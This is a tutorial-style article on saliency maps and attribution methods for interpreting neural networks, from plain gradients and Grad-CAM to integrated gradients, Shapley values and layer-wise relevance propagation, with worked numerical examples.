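# Saliency and significance maps for interpreting what deep learning models learn

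## What a saliency map is and what it can be asked

A saliency map gives each part of a neural network's input a value for how much that part matters to the network's output. If a network classifies a photograph as a dog, the map has the same shape as the photograph, and its brightest points mark the pixels with the largest effect on the score for "dog". Researchers compute these maps because nobody can tell how a deep network works just by looking at its millions of numerical settings. The method works on any input made of numbers, including temperatures on a weather grid or quantities from pure mathematics.

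### The network, its training and two gradients

A trained network is a function: numbers go in, a fixed sequence of arithmetic follows, and numbers come out. Each number in the input is an input feature. A network that sorts inputs into classes produces one number per class, the score (also called a logit), and the class with the highest score is the prediction. A last step, the softmax, turns the scores $S_v$ into probabilities:

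$$P_v = \frac{e^{S_v}}{\sum_i e^{S_i}}$$

Number theory provides a simple example. In *Murmurations, Mestre-Nagao sums, and Convolutional Neural Networks for elliptic curves*, Bieri, Costa and colleagues (2026) trained networks to predict the rank of an elliptic curve. Such a curve is an equation of the form $y^2 = x^3 + ax + b$, and its rank is roughly the number of independent solutions it has in fractions. One of their networks takes 1,229 input features, one for each prime number below 10,000. Each feature is computed from the number of solutions the equation has modulo that prime, rescaled to lie between −1 and 1. The network outputs four scores, one for each rank from 0 to 3.

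The model has about 1.3 million adjustable numbers, called weights, that determine how it turns an input into an output. Training starts with arbitrary weights. The training program runs a batch of examples with known answers through the model and computes the loss, a single number that measures how badly the outputs fit those answers. It then works out how the loss would change if each weight changed slightly, shifts every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats. An epoch is a stage of this process, usually one pass through the training data. Bieri and colleagues used ten batches of 3,000 curves per epoch, which is about one pass for their smallest curves. They allowed up to 300 epochs, and stopped sooner if accuracy on held-out curves had not improved for 30 epochs.

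Each training step slightly changes the function the network computes, so the network has different saliency maps after epoch 3 than after epoch 100. Comparing them requires checkpoints, which are copies of the network saved at chosen points in training.

A gradient is a list of rates at which some output changes as each of several quantities changes slightly. Training uses the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, while the data stay fixed. A saliency map in the narrow sense uses the gradient of a score with respect to the input, while the weights stay fixed:

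$$w_i(\mathbf{x}) = \frac{\partial S_c(\mathbf{x})}{\partial x_i}$$

Here $\mathbf{x}$ is the input, $x_i$ is one of its features and $c$ is the chosen class. In the elliptic-curve network, the training gradient has about 1.3 million entries and the saliency map has 1,229. If the score were a weighted sum of the input features plus a constant, these rates would be the weights, the same for every input. In a deep network the rates vary from input to input, and each set describes the function only near its own input.

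### Where the maps and their names came from

The term "saliency map" predates its use in deep learning. Itti and Koch (2001) trace it to a 1985 model of human visual attention by Christof Koch and Shimon Ullman, which centred on a two-dimensional map of how conspicuous each location in the visual field is. Itti, Koch and Niebur (1998), in *A Model of Saliency-Based Visual Attention for Rapid Scene Analysis*, turned the idea into a working program that combined image features at several scales into one map and picked out locations in order of decreasing saliency. As *Computational models* (2015) describes them, these maps leave out why a location stands out. They also involve no classifier, so a red berry among green leaves is conspicuous whether the question is about berries or leaves.

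In the neural-network sense, saliency depends on the network, the input and the class, so the same photograph has one map for "dog" and another for "sofa". The shared name can lead readers to confuse this sense of saliency with the other. The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) correctly defines the map as the gradient of the class score, but then describes a pixel with a large gradient as one the network is "looking at". The definition supports only the weaker claim that a small change to that pixel would change the score substantially.

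The gradient version grew out of work on explaining single classifications. Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues (2009), in *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions*, observed that most existing methods found the features that mattered over a whole dataset but could not explain why a particular case got its label. They proposed an "explanation vector", the gradient of the predicted class probability at the case in question. The sign of each entry shows whether the probability rises or falls as that feature increases, and the size shows how strongly. Their classifiers were not deep networks, but Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), who credit the earlier paper in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, applied a similar technique to a deep network trained on 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes. They took the gradient of the raw class score instead of the probability. They explained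 this choice for a companion technique, which generates an image typical of a class, by noting that a class's probability can rise merely because the scores of other classes fall.

Saliency maps have since acquired many other names. The textbook chapter *Saliency Maps* lists "sensitivity map", "pixel attribution map", "feature relevance" and several more for much the same family of methods. Some authors also use "significance map" as a synonym, but here it means a map of only those saliency values that pass a statistical test.

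### What would change the output, and what accounts for it

Sensitivity and attribution are easy to confuse, because both attach a number to each input feature. Sensitivity is how much the output would change if the feature changed. Attribution is the feature's share in the output as it stands. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, separate them with two investments. Suppose capital after ten years is

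$$C = 1.05\,x_1 + 10\,x_2$$

where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are the sums invested. The gradient is (1.05, 10), so anyone with a spare dollar should put it in the second investment. Now suppose the investor had put $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second. The final capital is $115,000, of which $105,000 came from the first investment and $10,000 from the second. The ranking has flipped, and neither answer is wrong.

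Attribution needs a baseline for comparison, which in the example is an investor who put in nothing. One can then require the shares to add up to the difference between the output at the actual input and the output at the baseline. This property is called completeness.

In a network, a feature's gradient and its contribution to the output can differ more than they do in the investment sum. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), which introduced the attribution method integrated gradients, considers a function that rises from 0 to 1 as its input grows and then stays flat. On the flat part the gradient is zero, although the input accounts for the whole rise. Baehrens and colleagues had earlier found a similar problem in a toy dataset with three clusters in a row, where the middle cluster belonged to a different class from its neighbours. The gradient vanished at the centre of the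 middle cluster, even though only horizontal position separated the classes. A zero in a gradient map is therefore poor evidence that a feature did not contribute to the output.

No map can show both the output's sensitivity to each feature and each feature's share of the output's distance from a baseline. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) proves this, and a linear model shows why. With D input features, the model has D weights and a constant, but a map has room for only D numbers. The model's sensitivities are the same at every input, so they can't serve as the shares, which must change whenever the output does.

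Ancona and colleagues call the two quantities "local" and "global" attribution. The terms are awkward because Baehrens and colleagues, like many others, use "local" for an explanation of one case and "global" for a summary over a dataset.

### One input or a whole dataset

Each saliency map is computed for a single input. To learn about the network in general, researchers average many maps, and the way they average determines what information is kept. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, give the example of ships. For some photographs the wheelhouse matters most to the classifier, for others the sails or the bow. The average of these maps highlights the centre of the picture, which is accurate but doesn't show how the classifier tells a ship from an aeroplane.

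In a more consequential case, Baehrens and colleagues trained a classifier to predict from counts of 142 molecular substructures whether a compound causes mutations in DNA, then computed gradients for 4,512 test compounds. When they averaged the gradients over all these compounds, nine of ten substructures that chemists already associated with mutation ranked near the top. The tenth was too rare in the training data. One of the nine was the epoxide group, but for steroids, almost all the epoxide gradients were just below zero. The classifier had learned that steroids are immune to the effect of epoxides, which chemists had known since 1983, but the overall average hid this.

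A feature that raises the score for half the inputs and lowers it for the rest can have an average saliency of zero. Bieri and colleagues computed two summaries over a fixed set of 3,000 test curves. The first averaged the absolute saliency values, which shows how strongly the network responds to each prime. The second kept the signs but averaged separately within each predicted rank. Because they used the same curves at every epoch, any change in the averages came from the network rather than the sample.

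### Three claims a map may be used for

Suppose a saliency map of a correctly classified photograph is bright in one corner. A reader might conclude that the corner influenced this prediction, that the model relies on such corners generally, or that things of this class really do have the feature shown there. These claims are about the prediction, the model and the thing modelled respectively, and each needs different evidence.

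Lapuschkin and colleagues examined an image classifier (of an older type, not a neural network) that was trained on a public collection of 9,963 photographs and recognised horses with high accuracy. They made their maps by dividing the classifier's output among the image's pixels. They did not use gradients because, in their view, a gradient shows only how the function varies locally and does not explain the prediction. For certain horse pictures, the map concentrated on a small tag in the lower left corner that named the picture's source. Nobody had noticed that about a fifth of the horse pictures had such a tag.

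So far this supports the claim about the prediction. To test the claim about the model, the researchers cut the tag out of horse pictures, and the classifier's output for "horse" weakened markedly. When they pasted a tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari, the classification switched from car to horse. The model did rely on the tag, but not for every picture. When the researchers grouped its maps by similarity, they also found horse pictures where the horse and rider mattered most, and others where wooden hurdles did. The claim about horses is false, because horses do not carry source tags.

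Test accuracy did not reveal the problem, because the test pictures came from the same collection and also contained the tags. A feature like this, which predicts the label in the collected data but not where the model will be used, is called a shortcut. *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019) reports that the same classifier recognised boats by water and trains by rails. A neural network trained on the same photographs gave nearly the same output for horses when the tag was removed, so the mistake was not an inevitable result of the data.

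The horse tag was easy to dismiss because everyone knows what a horse is, but in science the researcher often does not know the answer. The chemistry experiment includes both a known answer and an unknown one. Baehrens and colleagues could trust the steroid result on epoxides as chemistry because laboratory work had established it independently. Their gradients also suggested that a second group, aliphatic nitrosamine, is less harmful in steroids than in other compounds, but they knew of no discussion of this in the pharmaceutical literature. This second result was a hypothesis that only further chemistry could settle. The gradient doesn't help tell the two cases apart, because it reflects the classifier whether or not the classifier is right.

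### Maps and the study of a network's internal parts

A saliency map relates a network's inputs to its outputs and treats everything in between as a means of calculation. Lapuschkin and colleagues point out that computing one does not require understanding individual neurons, the network's small computing units. Bau's *Salience Maps* (2024) contrasts this kind of sensitivity analysis with the search for meanings in the neurons themselves. Mechanistic interpretability, the more ambitious form of this search, aims to reverse-engineer the procedure that the weights carry out.

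Elliptic curves allow a fairly direct comparison between saliency maps and analysis of a network's internals. A classical formula, the Mestre–Nagao sum, estimates a curve's rank by adding up the solution counts with weights that depend on the prime. Bieri and colleagues showed that the averaged saliency of their networks comes to resemble those weights late in training, which describes how the whole function responds to its inputs. Konda (2026), in the single-author preprint *Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic*, trained a different type of network to tell rank 0 from rank 1. In one representative network, 20 of the 512 neurons in one layer were enough to separate the ranks almost perfectly, and the input weights of the most discriminating neuron matched the formula's weights with a correlation of 0.95. This locates the formula in a particular part of the network, which no input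 map could do.

Attention weights can also be a poor guide to which inputs affect a network's output. These internal numbers set how much each input position feeds into the next stage, and in Konda's network they were largest for the primes 11 and 13. Konda then copied internal values from a run on one curve into a run on another to see which positions changed the output. The prime 31 had the largest effect, despite receiving almost no attention in the layer examined, and 11 was not in the top ten.

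## Computing a map from the gradient

A basic saliency map takes one forward pass through the network, one backward pass and a few decisions about display, some of which change what the map means. The first decision, made before any computation, is which output to explain.

### Score, probability or loss

Simonyan and colleagues differentiated the score of the chosen class. Differentiating its probability instead brings in all the other classes:

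$$\frac{\partial P_c}{\partial x_i} = P_c\left(\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x_i} - \sum_r P_r\,\frac{\partial S_r}{\partial x_i}\right)$$

*ECSEL* (2026), which introduces a classifier made of explicit equations, derives a version of this formula. A feature raises the probability of a class only if it raises that class's score by more than the probability-weighted average change across all classes. Suppose a classifier has only two classes, cat and dog, and brightening one pixel raises both scores equally. That pixel is bright in both score maps but black in both probability maps.

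The probability gradient also shrinks as the network becomes more confident. Rearranging the formula gives a factor $P_c(1-P_c)$, which is 0.25 when the probability is 0.5 and about 0.001 when it is 0.999. *Measuring and improving the quality of visual explanations* (2020) notes that Baehrens and colleagues already knew of this problem. The factor scales all values in a map equally, so it doesn't change the pattern in a single map, but confident cases contribute very little to an average over many inputs.

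The usual classification loss is $-\log P_c$, where $c$ is the correct class. Its gradient is the probability gradient divided by $-P_c$, so for one input the two gradients give the same pattern with opposite signs. Computing the loss requires a label, and if the network misclassifies the input, the map is for the true class rather than the predicted one. *Saliency Maps* describes the basic method as the gradient of the loss, but its recipe differentiates the score, so it's worth checking which one a piece of software uses.

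In *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"*, Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge (2025) repeated an experiment on nine image classifiers, shifting every pixel by at most 0.003, on a scale from 0 to 1, in the direction of the gradient's sign. Following the score gradient raised the class's score, while following a gradient with the same pattern as the probability gradient raised the class's probability and the classifier's accuracy. A probability map is therefore the better choice for asking why the network preferred one class to another. It also avoids an ambiguity in score gradients, because adding the same function of the input to every score changes those gradients without changing any probability.

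### Forwards, then backwards

On the forward pass, the program computes and stores every intermediate value. Many networks alternate weighted sums with a simple function called the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero:

$$\text{ReLU}(z) = \max(0, z)$$

The backward pass starts with the number 1 at the chosen output and works back towards the input. At a weighted sum, it multiplies by the weights. At a ReLU, it passes the number on if the ReLU's input on the forward pass was positive, and otherwise replaces it with zero. Where several routes connect an input feature to the output, it adds up their results. One backward pass gives the gradient for every feature, whereas altering features one at a time takes a new forward pass for each.

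A function of two features is small enough to do by hand:

$$f(x_1, x_2) = \text{ReLU}(2x_1 - x_2) + 0.5\,x_2$$

At the point (1, 1), the ReLU's input and output are both 1, so $f = 1.5$. Backpropagation gives a derivative of 2 for $x_1$. For $x_2$, it adds −1 through the ReLU and 0.5 through the direct path, so the gradient is (2, −0.5). At (0.4, 1), the ReLU's input is −0.2 and its output is 0, so $f = 0.5$. Only the direct path contributes to the gradient, which is (0, 0.5).

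Lowering $x_1$ by 0.6 has changed it from the more important feature to one with no importance, and the sign for $x_2$ has flipped. Both gradients are correct, but each holds only on its own side of the line $2x_1 = x_2$. Starting from (0.4, 1), raising $x_1$ to 0.5 leaves the output unchanged. Beyond that, the output rises by 2 for each unit of $x_1$, reaching 0.9 at $x_1 = 0.7$. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026), a paper on explaining language models, points out that a zero gradient at such a point means the function is flat there and does not show that the feature is unimportant elsewhere. A deep network has a boundary of this kind for each of its ReLUs.

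### Signs, colours and display

In a colour photograph, each pixel has three gradient entries, one each for red, green and blue. Simonyan and colleagues dropped the signs and kept the largest value:

$$M_{ij} = \max_k |w_{ijk}|$$

Here $i$ and $j$ give the pixel's position and $k$ its colour channel. A pixel with entries 0.2, −0.9 and 0.4 gets the value 0.9. They also averaged the maps from ten cropped and mirrored versions of each picture.

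Ancona and colleagues left this method out of their comparisons because the absolute value hides the difference between evidence for a class and evidence against it. In the two-feature example at (1, 1), the map would be (2, 0.5), which doesn't show that raising $x_2$ lowers the output. *SmoothGrad* (Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues, 2017) found that whether signed or absolute values work better depends on the data. For handwritten digits that are always white on black, a positive gradient indicates the class. For everyday photographs, absolute values gave clearer pictures. The paper suggests this is because the gradient for a ball changes sign depending on whether the ball is lighter or darker than its background. Scientific inputs are usually more like the digits, since "warmer" means the same thing everywhere on a weather grid, which is a reason to keep the signs.

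A few pixels usually have far larger gradients than the rest. If they set the brightness scale, the map can look almost entirely black. Smilkov and colleagues therefore cap the values at the 99th percentile.

### Saturation

The flat-topped function from *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* has a short formula:

$$f(x) = 1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - x)$$

The output levels off at $x = 1$. At $x = 2$, the ReLU receives −1 and passes no gradient back, so the gradient is 0 even though raising $x$ from 0 to 2 raised the output by 1. Researchers call this saturation.

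At $x = 2$ the whole output comes from the constant 1 in the formula. In a network, such constants are called biases. The review *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) reports that biases also contribute substantially to the output of deep networks in saturated regions.

Deleting features one by one does not solve the problem. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) gives an example with two inputs that can be written as $y = 1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - x_1 - x_2)$. At (1, 1), both gradients are zero. Setting one input to zero leaves $y$ at 1 because the other is enough to keep it there, while setting both to zero lowers $y$ to 0. Integrated gradients handles both examples by averaging the gradient along a path from a baseline to the input.

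### Input times gradient

The simplest step from sensitivity towards attribution is to multiply each gradient by the feature's value:

$$R_i = x_i\,\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x_i}$$

Multiplying the gradient by the input requires one extra multiplication per feature. According to Ancona and colleagues, the original purpose was to make maps sharper. For the two-feature function at (1, 1), the products are 2 and −0.5, which add up to the output, 1.5. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* proves that the products always add up to the output in a ReLU network without biases.

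In a network with biases, the attributions need not sum to the output. Shrikumar and colleagues consider a single ReLU that switches on at 10, $\text{ReLU}(x - 10)$. At $x = 9.99$, input times gradient is zero. At $x = 10.01$, the output is only 0.01, but the method assigns 10.01 to $x$, and the bias accounts for the remaining −10. A tiny change in the input therefore moves the attribution from 0 to about 10. The method also doesn't fix saturation, because multiplying the input by a zero gradient still gives zero.

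The formula has a built-in baseline of zero. *Not Just a Black Box* (2016) describes the product as a first-order estimate of how the output would change if the input were set to zero. This assumes the gradient stays constant as the input moves to zero. For the two-feature function at (1, 1), the estimate for $x_1$ is 2, but setting $x_1$ to zero lowers the output by 1, from 1.5 to 0.5, because the ReLU becomes inactive halfway. A single share can therefore be twice the effect of deleting its feature, even when the shares add up correctly.

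When the gradient is multiplied by the input, any feature with a value of zero gets a share of zero. Smilkov and colleagues note that if black has the value 0, the map can never highlight a black ball on a white background. The product can also show edges from the photograph that are absent from the gradient, so some of the extra sharpness may come from the picture. A practical advantage for scientific data is that changing the scale of the units leaves the product unchanged. For example, switching from metres to millimetres makes the gradient a thousand times smaller but the input value a thousand times larger. Moving the zero point, as in a switch from Celsius to kelvin, does change the product.

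### SmoothGrad

Gradient maps of photographs tend to look speckled. In one example from *Gradients of Counterfactuals* (2016), the network recognised a camera, but most of the pixels with high gradients lay outside the camera. Either those scattered pixels matter to the network's computation, or the gradient is a poor measure of importance.

Smilkov and colleagues propose that the gradient fluctuates at scales too small to mean anything. They moved one image gradually towards a noisy copy that looks the same to a person. The network classified every image along the way correctly, but the gradient at the pixel they tracked changed considerably. Their remedy, SmoothGrad, averages the maps of many noisy copies:

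$$\hat{M}_c(\mathbf{x}) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} M_c(\mathbf{x} + \boldsymbol{\varepsilon}_k), \qquad \boldsymbol{\varepsilon}_k \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2)$$

"SmoothGrad: removing noise by adding noise" recommends averaging the gradient maps of noisy copies of the image, using noise with a standard deviation $\sigma$ of 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values. Using more than 50 copies made little visible difference, so the method usually takes about 50 times as much computation as a plain gradient. The same averaging works with any other gradient-based map.

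Suppose both features in the two-feature function run from 0 to 1, and SmoothGrad adds 10% noise to the point (0.4, 1). About 19% of the noisy copies land on the other side of the boundary, where the gradient is (2, −0.5), and the average gradient is roughly (0.37, 0.31). The feature $x_1$ therefore reappears on the map, although its gradient at the original point is exactly zero. SmoothGrad thus measures average sensitivity in a neighbourhood of the input, and the noise level sets the neighbourhood's size.

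In this example, half the noisy copies have an $x_2$ above 1, which no real input has. *AdaptGrad* (2024) finds that such out-of-range samples add noise of their own to almost every SmoothGrad map, and puts their proportion as high as 12.6%.

The evidence for SmoothGrad is mostly visual. Its developers inspected a random sample of 200 images and judged its maps more coherent than plain gradients or integrated gradients. They acknowledge that they had no correct maps to compare with, and that the sharpening could have causes other than the one they propose. Their comparison supports the maps' plausibility (how well they match what a person expects to matter), but it doesn't show whether SmoothGrad's maps better match what the network uses.

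### Guided backpropagation

Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014), in *Striving for Simplicity*, wanted to see which parts of an image activate a given unit deep inside a network. They changed the rule for the backward pass at each ReLU. The ordinary rule blocks the backward value if the number that entered the ReLU was negative. Guided backpropagation also blocks it if the backward value itself is negative:

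$$R_{\text{in}} = \mathbf{1}[z > 0]\;\mathbf{1}[R_{\text{out}} > 0]\;R_{\text{out}}$$

Here $z$ is the number that entered the ReLU on the forward pass, $R_{\text{out}}$ is the value arriving from the output side, and each $\mathbf{1}$ equals 1 if its condition holds and 0 otherwise. *Automatic Photo Orientation Detection with Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023) explains that a pixel stands out only if it has a path to the output along which every ReLU is active and every derivative is positive. The method still takes one backward pass, and its maps are much cleaner than plain gradients.

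The values that guided backpropagation computes are no longer gradients, as Springenberg and colleagues say. For example, the saturating function $1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - x)$ has a gradient of 1 at $x = 0.5$, where it has not yet saturated. The backward value that reaches the ReLU is −1, because of the minus sign in front, so guided backpropagation discards it and gives $x$ no importance, even though the output depends only on $x$.

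The maps also depend only weakly on the class. In *Grad-CAM*, Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) show that guided backpropagation gives nearly the same map for "cat" as for "dog" on a picture containing both. They also showed 43 crowd workers maps of photographs containing two kinds of object and asked which kind each map depicted. The workers were right 44% of the time with guided backpropagation. *Saliency Maps* lists guided backpropagation among the methods that fail randomization tests, which check whether a map changes when the network's weights do.

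### Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM gives up pixel detail to get maps that differ between classes. It applies to convolutional networks, which slide small filters across an image. Each filter produces a feature map, a grid of numbers that record how strongly the filter responds at each place. Later layers have coarser grids and filters that respond to more complex patterns, such as parts of objects. The method has five steps:

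1. Run the image forwards and keep the feature maps $A^k$ of the last convolutional layer.
2. Run the class score $S_c$ backwards, but only as far as that layer.
3. For each feature map, average the gradient over all $Z$ positions in the grid to get one weight, $\alpha_k^c$.
4. Multiply each feature map by its weight, add them up and set negative totals to zero.
5. Stretch the result to the size of the image and lay it over the picture.

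Steps 3 and 4 are:

$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A_{ij}^k}, \qquad L^c = \text{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big)$$

Suppose that at one position the first feature map has the value 3 and a weight of 0.5, and the second has the value 4 and a weight of −0.5. The total is −0.5, and negative totals are set to zero, so this position stays blank. When Selvaraju and colleagues used the maps to draw boxes around objects, leaving out this step raised the error rate from 60% to 75%.

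Computing the map takes a forward pass and part of a backward pass. The map's resolution is only that of the last convolutional layer, which is a 14 by 14 grid in the networks that Selvaraju and colleagues mostly used. If the image is 224 pixels wide, each cell covers a block of 16 by 16 pixels, and the stretching in step 5 smooths the blocks without adding detail. In one of the group's failure cases, the map missed bicycles, perhaps because they were too thin for the grid. Earlier layers have finer grids, but their maps locate objects less well because the filters respond only to small local features.

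A coarse map can still be informative. Selvaraju and colleagues trained a network to tell doctors from nurses, and Grad-CAM highlighted faces and hairstyles. In the training images, 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. After the researchers balanced the training set, accuracy on a more balanced test set rose from 82% to 90%.

The choice of target, score or probability, matters here too. Eriksson and colleagues took bird photographs for which the network had at least two serious candidates, and applied a form of Grad-CAM that keeps negative values. They then blurred everything except the regions that counted in favour of the second most likely species. In the original pictures, that species had 0.29 of the top two species' combined probability. Blurring raised its share to 0.46 when the map was computed from the score, and to 0.76 when it was computed from the probability.

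Averaging the gradients in step 3 is clearly justified only for networks whose class score is a weighted sum of averaged feature maps, because there the $\alpha_k^c$ equal those weights up to a constant. For other networks, Bau notes, the argument for averaging is that it works in practice. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies the map by the one from guided backpropagation to recover fine detail. The crowd workers identified the right object 61% of the time with Guided Grad-CAM, but it still leaves out negative evidence.

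### Which variant answers which question

Different variants can give conflicting maps of the same picture. In an example from *Saliency Maps*, a network labelled a photograph of a dog with a book "greyhound" with a probability of 35%. The plain gradient and SmoothGrad highlighted the dog and some areas around the book, while Grad-CAM highlighted only the book. Nobody knows what the correct map would be, but the methods measure different things, so we should expect some disagreement.

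| Variant | Question it answers | Cost for one input |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient of the score | How much would a small change in this feature change the class's score? | One forward and one backward pass |
| Gradient of the probability | Would a small change in this feature favour the class over its rivals? | One forward and one backward pass |
| Input times gradient | Roughly how much of the score would go if this feature were zero, assuming a constant gradient? | One forward and one backward pass |
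| SmoothGrad | How sensitive is the score to this feature, on average, near this input? | About 50 forward and backward passes |
| Guided backpropagation | Which pixels connect to the output through active units and positive derivatives only? | One forward and one backward pass |
| Grad-CAM | In which regions does a late layer respond to patterns that raise the class's score? | One forward and part of a backward pass |

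## Dividing a prediction among the inputs

Input times gradient assigns zero to a saturated feature, and in a network with biases its attributions may not add up to the output. Both problems arise because the method uses the gradient at a single point. To account for the whole output, a method must also use information about how the output changes between the baseline and the input.

### Integrated gradients

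Suppose the input changes steadily from the baseline $\mathbf{x}'$ to its actual value $\mathbf{x}$ along a straight line:

$$\mathbf{x}(\alpha) = \mathbf{x}' + \alpha(\mathbf{x} - \mathbf{x}'), \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1$$

During a small step $\Delta\alpha$, feature $i$ moves by $(x_i - x'_i)\,\Delta\alpha$. This changes the output by about that distance times the gradient at the current point. Crediting each such change to the feature that caused it, and adding up the credits along the whole line, gives the method that *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* named integrated gradients:

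$$\text{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f(\mathbf{x}(\alpha))}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

A feature's attribution is its total change multiplied by its average gradient on the way. The proof of completeness takes one line, in which the second step is the chain rule:

$$f(\mathbf{x}) - f(\mathbf{x}') = \int_0^1 \frac{d}{d\alpha} f(\mathbf{x}(\alpha))\,d\alpha = \sum_i (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f(\mathbf{x}(\alpha))}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha = \sum_i \text{IG}_i$$

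The saturating function $1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - x)$ had a gradient of 0 at $x = 2$. With a baseline of 0, integrated gradients averages the gradient along the path from 0 to 2, where it is 1 on the first half and 0 on the second. Multiplying the average of 0.5 by the feature's change of 2 gives an attribution of 1, which is the whole rise in the output. In the version with two inputs, where deleting either one changed nothing, each gets 0.5. Integrated gradients also removes the jump in the attribution for $\text{ReLU}(x - 10)$. At $x = 10.01$, it assigns 0.01 to the feature, while input times gradient assigned 10.01.

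In practice, a program replaces the integral with a sum over points along the line, and each point needs a forward and a backward pass. *Global Explanations of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that 20 to 300 points bring the result within 5% of the integral. Completeness means the attributions should add up to the difference between two easily computed outputs. If they don't, the sum needs more points.

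Completeness holds for any smooth path from the baseline to the input, not only the straight line. For $f = x_1 x_2$, with (0, 0) as the baseline and (1, 1) as the input, the straight line gives each feature 0.5. A path that raises $x_1$ first and then $x_2$ gives 0 to $x_1$ and 1 to $x_2$, because the output stays at 0 until $x_2$ starts to move.

The argument for the straight line is that it treats the features alike. The original paper claimed that integrated gradients was the only method with a list of desirable properties. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, note that later work found counterexamples. They offer four lists of properties that only integrated gradients satisfies within a class of methods. One list includes completeness and linearity, where linearity means that the attributions for a sum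 of two models are the sums of their attributions. These proofs support the straight line as a convention, but they don't determine which baseline to use, and a later theorem shows that complete and linear methods can still mislead.

### Shapley values and the meaning of removal

Another approach uses a method from game theory that Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for dividing a joint payoff among players. For a network, the players are the input features and the payoff is the output. Features are added one at a time, and each is credited with the change in output that it causes. Because this change depends on which features were added earlier, the Shapley value averages a feature's credit over every possible order.

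This example uses the two-feature function from the previous section, $f = \text{ReLU}(2x_1 - x_2) + 0.5\,x_2$, at the input (1, 1). If an absent feature has the value 0, the output is 0 with neither feature, 2 with only $x_1$, 0.5 with only $x_2$ and 1.5 with both.

- If $x_1$ arrives first, it adds 2, and $x_2$ then takes away 0.5.
- If $x_2$ arrives first, it adds 0.5, and $x_1$ then adds 1.

The averages are 1.5 for $x_1$ and 0 for $x_2$. For $d$ features the general formula is

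$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \not\ni i} \frac{|S|!\,(d - |S| - 1)!}{d!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

where $v(S)$ is the output when only the features in the set $S$ are present. The fraction is the probability that exactly the features in $S$ come before $i$ in a random order.

Integrated gradients gives 2 and −0.5 for the same function, input and baseline. Both methods' attributions add up to 1.5, but they differ because the ReLU is active along the straight line from (0, 0) to (1, 1), whereas the Shapley calculation also evaluates the function at (0, 1), where the ReLU is inactive. At the input (0.4, 1), the ReLU is inactive along the whole line, so integrated gradients gives $x_1$ zero. The Shapley value gives it 0.4, because adding $x_1$ before $x_2$ would raise the output by 0.8. So a zero from integrated gradients means only that the feature had no effect along that path.

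Computing exact Shapley values for $d$ features takes one forward pass for every subset of them, or $2^d$ passes. That is about a million passes for 20 features, and a 370-digit number for the 1,229 features of the elliptic-curve network. Researchers therefore sample random orders of the features, or use approximations such as those in SHAP, a widely used set of methods that Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced in 2017. KernelSHAP fits a weighted linear model to the network's outputs on sampled subsets. Deep SHAP computes Shapley values for small parts of the network and passes them backwards through it.

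Networks can't usually run with an input missing, so "absent" needs a definition. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of these methods, distinguishes three definitions. A program can replace the absent feature with a fixed reference value, as above. It can also try values drawn from a set of reference inputs and average the outputs, or average the outputs only over values that are likely given the features still present.

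The definition of an absent value can determine whether an unused feature gets credit. Suppose a model returns $x_1$ and ignores $x_2$, and the two features are always equal in the data, half the time at 0 and half the time at 1. At the input (1, 1), the output is 0.5 above average. Drawing absent values independently of the present ones gives all 0.5 to $x_1$. Requiring absent values to fit the present ones gives each feature 0.25, because knowing either feature reveals the other. This second answer is wrong about the model, which never uses $x_2$, but right about which measurements carry information about the prediction.

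Sarpong and Commey describe a dispute over this choice. One side objects that the conditional version confuses association with causation, and the other that independent replacement runs the model on inputs that never occur, such as (1, 0) in this example, where training did not determine its behavior. Independent replacement is better for claims about what the model relies on, provided the result does not come mainly from the unrealistic inputs.

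### Passing relevance backwards

Layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP, starts with the output and divides it among the units of the layer below, then divides each unit's share among the units below that, until it reaches the input. Lapuschkin and colleagues used it for the horse pictures. The basic rule divides the relevance $R_k$ of a unit in proportion to what each lower unit $j$ contributed to it:

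$$R_j = \sum_k \frac{a_j w_{jk}}{\sum_{j'} a_{j'} w_{j'k}}\,R_k$$

Here $a_j$ is the value of unit $j$ on the forward pass and $w_{jk}$ is the weight of its connection to unit $k$. The shares in each layer add up to the output, except for what the biases absorb.

In the two-feature function at (1, 1), the output of 1.5 consists of 1 from the ReLU and 0.5 directly from $x_2$. The ReLU received 2 from $x_1$ and −1 from $x_2$, so dividing its output of 1 in proportion gives 2 to $x_1$ and −1 to $x_2$. Adding the direct 0.5 to $x_2$ makes the final shares 2 and −0.5. Input times gradient gives the same shares, because the basic rule always reduces to it in a ReLU network without biases. The rule therefore has the same problems as that method.

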